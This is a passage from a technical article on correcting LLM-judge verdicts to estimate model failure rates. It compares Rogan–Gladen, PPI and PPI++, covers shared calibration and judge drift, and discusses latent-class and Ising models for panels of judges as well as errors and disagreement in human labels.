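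The flag rate can't show which change has happened. This judge would flag 36% of responses if 32% failed, or if 20% failed and its FPR were 0.25. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a similar result for judges that report probabilities. A method with labels only from the old data cannot tell some pairs of situations apart, and its corrected probabilities must be badly wrong for at least one situation in each pair.

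### When only the failure rate changes

Lee and colleagues' argument for Rogan–Gladen, outlined earlier, assumes that the failure rate differs between the labelled responses and new data, while the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. People label a fixed set of responses once, often to study the judge's errors, but new data arrive in batches of varying quality, so the failure rate can change.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods using their simulated judge with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10. Half of the 1,000 new responses were failures, while the share of failures among the 200 older, labelled responses varied from 25% to 75%. Over 10,000 repetitions, Rogan–Gladen was unbiased at every share, and the other corrections were biased whenever the old and new failure rates differed. By the formula above, at either end of that range PPI is off by 10 percentage points, the regression estimator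 by 16 to 18, and the old human failure rate by 25. The simulated judge had the same error rates in both datasets, so these results illustrate the algebra but don't test whether a real judge's error rates would stay the same.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran a similar test on 9,999 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The first answer won 51% of comparisons in the test data. When they varied that share from 30% to 70% in the labelled data, the average size of the Rogan–Gladen bias stayed below 0.007. Their own method, which predicts the human label from the judge's score as the regression estimator does, was off by −0.14 at one end of the range and +0.14 at the other. But when the labelled and test data had the same share, its root mean squared error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

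That difference in precision matters when the failure rate has changed only slightly. Suppose 25% of 100 old labelled responses are failures and the new rate is 20%. With the running example's judge and unlimited judge labels, the root mean squared error is about 5.6 percentage points for Rogan–Gladen, 4.7 for PPI++ and 4.4 for PPI. The two black-box methods, PPI and PPI++, are biased here, but Rogan–Gladen's noise adds more error than their bias does. If 50% of the old labelled responses are failures instead, Rogan–Gladen is clearly better, with an error of about 6 points, compared with 18 for PPI++ and 11 for PPI.

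### Comparing two models with one set of labels

Developers often want to know which of two models has the lower failure rate. A convenient approach would be to label responses from one model, estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, and use those rates to correct its verdicts on both. Fiedler calls this shared calibration and shows that it leaves no real choice between PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen.

Suppose people have labelled only model A's responses. To estimate model B's failure rate, PPI++ would start with A's human-labelled failure rate and add λ times the gap between the judge's flag rates on B and A. If both sets of responses came from the same population, that gap would average zero, so the analyst could choose λ purely for precision. When the judge has the same TPR and FPR on two different models, the gap averages J(θ_B − θ_A), where J = TPR − FPR and θ is a model's true failure rate. Only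 λ = 1/J recovers θ_B − θ_A, and PPI++ with that weight is Rogan–Gladen. The same argument applies to any method that infers the difference in failure rates from the flag rates and one shared set of labels.

The FPR cancels out in the comparison, so the estimated difference is the gap between the two flag rates divided by J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue for choosing judges by J, because the same true difference produces a larger gap in flag rates when J is higher.

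Dividing by a positive J never changes the sign of the difference between two models. If the judge favours the wrong model, shared calibration keeps the ranking wrong and widens the gap. In the example with the higher FPR, the two models fail equally often, but the judge flags 28% of one model's responses and 36% of the other's. Shared calibration turns that 8-point gap into a 12-point difference in estimated failure rates. With J = 0.3, the same gap would become 27 points.

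Collot and colleagues assume that each judge has the same error rates on every model, but they also recommend labelling responses from several models to capture biases towards particular ones. Pooling those labels into a single TPR and FPR would not correct for these biases, just as pooling the average error does not correct for them in PPI. In the example, pooling equal numbers of labels from both models gives an FPR of 0.20 and a J of 0.60, and the false difference rises to 13 points. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses an LLM judge to compare models and similarly depends on the judge being equally accurate on both.

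Fiedler simulated two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points and a judge that was equally good at recognising right and wrong answers. When J differed by only 0.05 between the models, the shared Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true accuracy difference too rarely even at moderate J, and coverage worsened as J fell. In other simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and rose for the other. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, shared Rogan–Gladen had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected judge. PPI++ with labels from both models kept roughly 95% coverage throughout. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels avoided most of the bias, but its estimates varied much more.

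### Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5

Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, mentioned earlier, used Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The judges received each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and assessed whether it led to the right answer. The true labels came from the answer key. The labelled set was a random third of the questions, or 430 in maths and 239 in biology.

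Shared calibration used labels for Qwen 2.5 only, as if it were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new challenger. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, with 95% intervals:

| Subject and true difference | Judge | Naive | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, +0.003 | Mistral Large | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) |
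| Maths, +0.003 | Gemma 4 31B | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |
| Biology, +0.048 | Mistral Large | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |
| Biology, +0.048 | Gemma 4 31B | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but shared Rogan–Gladen estimated that it was 33 points less accurate with Mistral Large as the judge and 22 points less accurate with Gemma 4 31B. Both intervals excluded zero. The naive differences already had the wrong sign, and the correction enlarged them by roughly dividing them by Qwen 2.5's J, which was 0.38 with Mistral Large and 0.53 with Gemma 4 31B.

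The judges' error rates differed more between models on right answers than on wrong ones, although Fiedler stresses how poorly the judges recognised Gemma 3's wrong answers. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's. By the bias formula, the differences in error rates account for about 46 of the 52 points by which shared Rogan–Gladen underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy. The judges saw only the reasoning, so one possible cause is that Gemma 3 more often reached the right answer without explaining it fully. This is a more extreme case of the higher FPR in the earlier example.

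PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma 3 as more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but overestimated the difference almost threefold. It put Gemma 3's accuracy about four points too high and Qwen 2.5's five or six points too low, probably because of an unlucky draw of labelled questions. The two judges' results aren't independent evidence, because both corrections used the same labelled questions.

Fiedler also tested law and engineering. Across the four subjects and two judges, the shared Rogan–Gladen interval did not contain the true difference in six of eight cases, and the PPI++ interval did not contain it in one. Rogan–Gladen intervals with separate labels for each model always contained it, but they were often too wide to be useful.

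### Checking the judge on both models

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before relying on a shared correction. In biology this would have given a clear warning, because J was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 with Mistral Large and 0.35 lower with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded zero. In maths both intervals included zero, yet shared Rogan–Gladen still produced a false difference. Fiedler therefore treats these checks as possible warnings and doesn't consider passing them enough to justify sharing labels.

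The difference in J between two models can also be zero when the judge's error rates differ. If the judge is stricter towards one model, its TPR and FPR can both be 0.10 higher for that model. J is then the same for both models, but the flag rate is 10 points higher for the one judged more strictly. With J = 0.65, a Rogan–Gladen correction that uses shared error rates is then wrong by about 15 points.

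Something similar happened in engineering, where Mistral Large was more lenient towards Gemma 3. It caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and wrongly flagged 30% of its right ones, compared with 80% and 35% for Qwen 2.5. The difference in J was −0.10, with an interval that included zero, but shared Rogan–Gladen put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2. The interval for the difference in TPR, −0.25 to −0.07, did exclude zero, so developers should compare TPR and FPR separately as well as J.

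These checks need labelled responses from every model, so they lose much of the saving in labels that shared calibration offers. They also often miss real differences in small samples. Suppose a team labels 100 responses from each model in the example where the FPR rises from 0.15 to 0.25. Comparing the two FPRs would detect the change only about 36% of the time, and comparing the two values of J about 11% of the time. PPI++ could use the same 100 labels from the second model to estimate that model's failure rate directly, with a standard error of about 0.036, without assuming that the judge treats both models alike.

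Shared calibration makes more sense when a team will reuse the results many times. Fiedler notes that once a team has shown a judge is stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share labels.

### How stable judges are in practice

Landesberg and Narayan found that a correction can carry over between closely related models. They used GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and treated scores from GPT-5 as the truth, so the study measures agreement between LLMs rather than with people. They fitted the correction on responses from Llama 3.3 70B, then applied it to a second run of the same model, to the same model with a different system prompt, and to the larger Llama 3.1 405B. In all three, the average remaining error was not clearly different from zero. For a model told to give poor, confusing answers, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction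 also failed when GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, with scores 0.065 too high compared with unit tests.

The three successes all involved Llama models, which may explain the contrast with Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Landesberg and Narayan advise checking each new model with 50 to 200 labels. For the judge in the running example, a check with 50 labels would reliably detect only average errors of about 13 points or more, while one with 200 labels would detect errors of about 6 points or more.

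Corrections transfer less well between tasks. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections to judges' stated probabilities on one task and applied them to another, in 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and pair of tasks. The eight tasks included maths, coding and summarisation. Similar accuracy on two tasks was only a weak sign that a correction would transfer. The correlation between the gap in accuracy between tasks and the resulting error was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 with a second answering model.

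A formal test for failed transfers had a power of only 0.13 even with 1,024 labels. A simple correction fitted to 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a correction from the old task. The two corrections had different mathematical forms, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. Most of the judges were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. These corrections predict correctness from the judge's score, so the study provides little evidence about whether TPR and FPR would have stayed the same.

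A judge can also change over time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured what happened when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of chatbot responses and summaries. Average scores on different qualities changed by between −0.008 and +0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. Telling the original judge to grade more strictly had a larger effect, lowering most scores, one of them by 0.23. If a similar change in the judge raised the running example's flag rate by 0.07, reusing the labels would make the Rogan–Gladen estimate wrong by 11 percentage points, PPI by 7 and PPI++ by about 4.

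Changes to the judge are easier to handle, because the team can run the new judge on the old labelled responses without paying for more human labels. To detect unannounced changes, Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled responses and regularly has the current judge regrade them. Because the responses and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the judge's average error on them must come from the judge. With 200 such responses and one regrading for every five new items, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 responses and one regrading for every twenty new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

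This check can't detect that a judge's error rates are different on a new model's responses. In the example where the FPR rises to 0.25, the judge would grade the old responses exactly as before. Only human labels on the new model's responses can reveal the change.

### Combining old labels with a few new ones

Old labels are still useful if the team uses them only to choose λ. People then label a random sample of the new responses, and the team calculates the PPI++ estimate from the new labels with the old λ. Because λ is fixed in advance, a change in the failure rate or in the judge's error rates can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it.

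Reusing the old λ also avoids the loss of precision from estimating it on a tiny sample. For the running example's judge, 20 new labels would again be worth about 30 human-only labels, instead of 23 when λ is estimated from the new labels. Even if the FPR had risen to 0.25, making the old λ too high, they would still be worth about 24.

If TPR and FPR have stayed the same, Rogan–Gladen with 100 old labels needs no new ones. For this judge, at a failure rate of 20%, its estimate is about as precise as PPI++ would be with 33 new labels and the old λ, so relying on the old error rates saves the team about 33 human labels per new model.

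## Several judges, no human labels, and mistaken human labels

Every method so far needs some human labels. If several judges grade the same responses, a latent-class model can estimate the failure rate and each judge's error rates without them. It treats the true label as a hidden, or latent, variable and finds the error rates that best explain how often the judges agree. Dawid and Skene introduced this approach in 1979 for clinicians whose records of the same patients differed, and Hui and Walter published a version for diagnostic tests in 1980.

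### Estimating error rates from agreement

One judge is not enough, because its verdicts provide only one number, the flag rate, while the model has three unknowns: θ, TPR and FPR. A flag rate of 31% could mean a failure rate of 31% if the judge is perfect, or 24.6% if it is the running example's judge.

With K judges, the verdicts on a response can combine in 2ᴷ ways. The probabilities of these combinations add up to 1, so the data provide 2ᴷ − 1 separate numbers. If the judges' errors are independent given the true label, the unknowns are θ and two error rates per judge, or 2K + 1 in total.

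| Judges | Numbers from the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Three judges are therefore the usual minimum. Hui and Walter needed only two tests because they applied them to two populations with different disease rates, which gives six numbers from which to estimate six unknowns. Their method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. For LLM judges, the two populations could be responses from two models, but Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 shows that this assumption can fail badly.

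The calculation works because judges whose errors are independent can agree more often than chance only if their verdicts depend on the true label. The covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2 is θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂, where J₁ and J₂ are their values of Youden's J. Multiplying the covariance of judges 1 and 2 by that of judges 1 and 3, and dividing by that of judges 2 and 3, gives θ(1 − θ)J₁². A similar statistic involving all three judges at once then separates θ from J₁.

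Analysts usually fit the model iteratively, starting with the majority vote as a provisional label for each response. They estimate each judge's error rates from these labels, use those rates to calculate the probability that each response is a failure, re-estimate the rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. A failure rate of 20% would fit the data equally well as one of 80% with every judge's TPR and FPR swapped, so the analyst also has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

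### Two judges with a shared blind spot

LLM judges are unlikely to make independent errors, because developers train them on overlapping text, align them with similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs.

Suppose 20% of responses fail, and a quarter of those failures are fluent but wrong answers that judges A and B cannot tell from good ones. A and B each catch 90% of the other failures, and flag 15% of both the fluent failures and the acceptable responses. Judge C has no blind spot. It catches 80% of all failures and flags 15% of acceptable responses, like the judge in the running example. With unlimited data, the latent-class model would give these results:

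| | Truth | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TPR of A and B | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| FPR of A and B | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TPR of C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR of C | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The model counts only the failures that A and B can detect and treats every other output as acceptable. When C correctly flags a fluent failure, the model therefore counts it as a false alarm, and it ranks A and B above C even though C has the highest J. The mistake can't be detected from the verdicts because the model fits them perfectly. A fourth judge would provide more data than the model needs for fitting, so the fit could be checked, but if every judge missed the same failures, adding more judges would not expose the mistake.

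Asking one judge several times is even less informative than asking several judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item in every model and prompt it examined. If that correlation were 0.8, ten verdicts would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. When verdicts are correlated in this way, a latent-class model that assumes independence is biased as well as overconfident. To correct for this, the paper adds one parameter for the correlation within items, but this requires assuming that the correlation has a particular form.

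*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption. The verdicts alone then put no limits on θ, because any failure rate is consistent with them if the judges might be useless. Further assumptions can narrow θ to a range. For example, suppose the judges unanimously flag 10% of responses, unanimously pass 60%, and disagree on the rest. If at least 90% of the unanimous flags are right and at most 5% of the unanimous passes are wrong, the failure rate is between 9% and 43%.

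### Modelling the dependence between judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges. If vⱼ is judge j's verdict, the probability of a set of verdicts, given the true label, is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j flags responses with that label, and the coupling Wⱼₖ sets how strongly judges j and k tend to flag together. If every coupling is zero, the judges are independent. If the couplings are the same for failures and acceptable responses, the best way to label a response is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If they differ, agreement between particular judges is evidence in itself.

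The paper gives an example in which judges 1 and 3 usually agree and judge 2 usually differs from them. When judges 2 and 3 vote 1 and judge 1 votes 0, the probability that the true label is 1 is about 4%. A model that assumes independence gives 97%, even with the correct error rates for every judge. This pattern occurs on about one item in 400. Across all eight patterns, the independence assumption raises the share of wrong labels from 13.8% to 16.2%.

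Balasubramanian and colleagues then tested the method with ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They fitted each model to between 1,000 and 3,000 items without using the true labels, which gave these accuracies:

| Task | Majority vote | Independent judges | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
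| Toxic comments | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Correctness of news summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The gains over the independent model are 6 to 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly coupled pair on every task, but choosing judges from different companies would not have made them independent. On relevance, the average coupling was 0.375 between models from different companies and 0.400 between Anthropic's models. On summaries, DeepSeek's two models were slightly less coupled than the average pair from different companies.

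The model still assumes that pairwise terms capture all the dependence. By the same parameter count as before, it needs at least four judges if the couplings are the same for both labels and at least five if they differ. The paper's theory assumes that the analyst already knows the true model, and does not show that fitting it to unlabelled data recovers the right parameters. The experiments measure accuracy on individual items, so with 79% accuracy the estimated failure rate could be nearly exact or off by as much as 21 points, depending on whether the errors cancel.

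*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead models the cause of the dependence. It assumes that scores reflect the true quality of a response and hidden confounders, such as its length or style, that sway several judges at once. For yes-or-no labels, the method divides the judges into three groups whose verdicts must be independent given both quality and confounder. It then treats one of the hidden factors as quality, by default the one behind the largest shared variation in the scores. If every judge strongly preferred long answers, that factor could be length.

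The tests covered 12 sets of results with 11 to 20 small judges. CARE had the lowest average error on all six scoring tasks. The largest reported reduction in error, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, where averaging the scores was already much better than majority voting. CARE reduced error by 9% relative to averaging.

One or the other of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six classification and preference tasks, but the better version varied by task. On one dataset of preferences between Reddit answers, one version had the highest accuracy of all the methods (69.5%) and the other had the lowest (54.3%). The Dawid–Skene model beat majority voting on three tasks and lost to it on the other three, twice by about 15 points. A developer without labels would not know which method to trust. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated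 items to identify the quality factor when the default rule is in doubt.

### Combining the verdicts and correcting them with human labels

A developer who can get even a few dozen human labels can use several judges more safely. They can combine all the verdicts into one prediction, for instance by majority vote, and correct its average error with a random sample of human labels. As with a single judge, PPI remains valid however the verdicts depend on one another. A latent-class or Ising model can supply the prediction, and mistakes in that model make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their models fit into this framework.

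In the blind-spot example, the majority vote has a ρ² of 0.50. With unlimited judge labels, PPI++ using the majority vote would make 100 human labels as precise as about 200, compared with 150 using judge C alone. The latent-class estimate stays five points too low however many responses the judges grade. PPI++ with the majority vote would reach a standard error of five points with about 32 human labels, or slightly more once the error in estimating λ is included.

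Using the labels to learn how to combine the judges is harder. Ten judges can produce 1,024 patterns of verdicts, far too many to estimate a human failure rate for each from a few labels. A majority vote or a latent-class probability combines the verdicts into one score without human labels, so all the labels can be used for the correction. A developer who trains a combined predictor on human labels needs separate labels for the correction, or cross-fitting, as with a tuned judge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that with a fixed number of labels, calibrating the whole panel usually gave better predictions than keeping only the most accurate judges.

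### Predicting which verdicts are reliable

Other methods estimate how reliable each verdict is. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a system that chooses which judges to use for each response. For every judge and type of rating, it trains a model to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. It then averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to those that rank higher.

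Jury-on-Demand needs many human labels. Li and colleagues used 60% of their human-rated data for training and another 20% for tuning. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure how well the system ranked responses in the remaining 20%. When judging whether retrieved documents supported the answers, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a fixed weighted average, 0.63 for the best single judge, and 0.58 for a simple average of all ten judges. Some, but not all, of what the system learned carried over to new subject areas.

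An accurate ranking doesn't guarantee an accurate average. If every score were too high by 0.2, Kendall's tau would not change, but the average would also be too high by 0.2. Li and colleagues tried calibrating the judges' scores to human ones, which sometimes made the bias worse.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score that needs no human labels but requires each judge's probability for its verdict. The score rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's probability is uncertain or differs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and when verdicts change after swapping the order of the answers or altering the grading instructions. Across five benchmarks, the majority verdict was wrong on an average of about 27% of items. It was wrong on 14.7% of the half with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% when the best alternative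 score was used to select the half.

The method also ranked errors better than the alternatives when at least 80% of judges agreed. In one case all the judges gave the same wrong verdict, but the risk score was high because their verdicts were sensitive to how they were asked. The score would not reveal a bias that all the judges share under every condition, and Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict. On Chatbot Arena, 19.5% of verdicts in the lower-risk half were wrong.

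These scores are useful for deciding which responses people should review, but reviewing only the riskiest ones does not give the overall failure rate. Choi and colleagues calculate what such a review can establish about that rate. If people check the riskiest 20% of responses and find that 40% of them are failures, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the others fail, to 88%, if they all do.

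Random sampling within each level of risk solves this problem, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues tested it by grouping GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a root mean squared error of 2.5 percentage points. Sampling the same number of answers from each group gave 4.6 points, which is worse than the 2.8 expected from ignoring confidence.

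### When the human labels are wrong

The methods above assume human labels are correct, but people also miss failures and reject acceptable responses. Suppose that, compared with a careful expert panel, human labellers catch 90% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of acceptable responses. Suppose also that their errors are independent of the judge's, and that the judge's real TPR and FPR are 0.80 and 0.15.

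| | True failure rate 20% | True failure rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Share that people call failures | 22% | 6.7% |
| Judge's apparent TPR | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Judge's apparent FPR | 0.17 | 0.15 |

At a true failure rate of 2%, most of the responses that people call failures are acceptable. When the judge correctly passes them, its apparent TPR falls. If people and the judge make the same mistakes, its apparent TPR can instead be too high. For example, if people never raise a false alarm but miss 10% of failures, and a judge with a true TPR of 0.80 misses all of those too, its apparent TPR is 0.80/0.90 = 0.89.

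On a random sample, both families of methods estimate the share that people would call failures, here 22% or 6.7%. More human labels make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the true rate. Choi and colleagues show that known human error rates allow a correction, which is the Rogan–Gladen formula with people in place of the judge. Here it gives (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20. A developer can apply the same correction to a PPI++ estimate without assuming anything about how human and judge errors are related, but recovering the judge's true TPR and FPR requires those errors to be independent given the truth.

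The human error rates usually have to come from responses that experts have checked carefully. When failures are rare, the estimate of the human FPR must be very precise. At a true failure rate of 2%, an FPR that is wrong by 0.02 shifts the estimated failure rate by 2.3 points, which is more than the true rate. If nobody knows the human error rates, a single label per response cannot identify the true failure rate. Several labels per response might, but a latent-class model of the labellers would again have to assume something about how their errors are related.

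Human errors also weaken the main argument for reusing TPR and FPR. In the earlier example, the failure rate fell from 50% in the old labelled data to 20% in the new data, and Rogan–Gladen gave exactly 0.20. With the human errors assumed here, the old labels would give an apparent TPR of 0.77 and FPR of 0.21, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 0.12. PPI would give 0.28. The judge's apparent error rates depend on how common failures are, even though the actual error rates of the judge and the people are the same in both datasets.

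### When competent people disagree

Some responses have no single correct label. Two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is toxic without either making a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish forced choice, where each person must pick one answer, from response sets, where each person can select every answer they consider reasonable.

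Suppose 40% of people think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 40% think only "not toxic" is, and 20% would accept either. If those 20% choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one, only 40% of the forced choices are "toxic", although 60% of people consider that label reasonable. If a comment counts as toxic when at least half of people endorse the label, this one is not toxic when people must pick one label, but toxic when they can pick every label they find reasonable. The forced choices alone don't reveal how many people would have accepted either answer, but a "maybe" option for such cases would record this.

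This also affects the choice of judge, because an LLM may resolve ambiguous cases differently from people. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that misleading human ratings also make PPI results misleading. PPI still gives a valid estimate of an average rating, but that may not be what the developer wants to know. If 30% of people would reject each response, and one random person labels each sampled response, PPI estimates a failure rate of 30%, even though there are no responses that most people would reject.

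| Approach | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| PPI, PPI++ or Rogan–Gladen, with one random person per sampled response | The average share of people who would call a response a failure |
| The same estimates, corrected for human error rates | The failure rate by the standard used to measure those error rates |
| A latent-class model of LLM judges alone | The size of the hidden group that best explains the judges' agreement |
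| Response sets with a cutoff | The share of responses for which enough people consider "failure" a reasonable label |

Estimating the share of responses that most people would reject takes several ratings per response. In simulations with many ambiguous items, Guerdan and colleagues found that decisions based on one rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. With only 300 ratings, however, collecting three per response leaves 100 labelled responses for correcting the judge.
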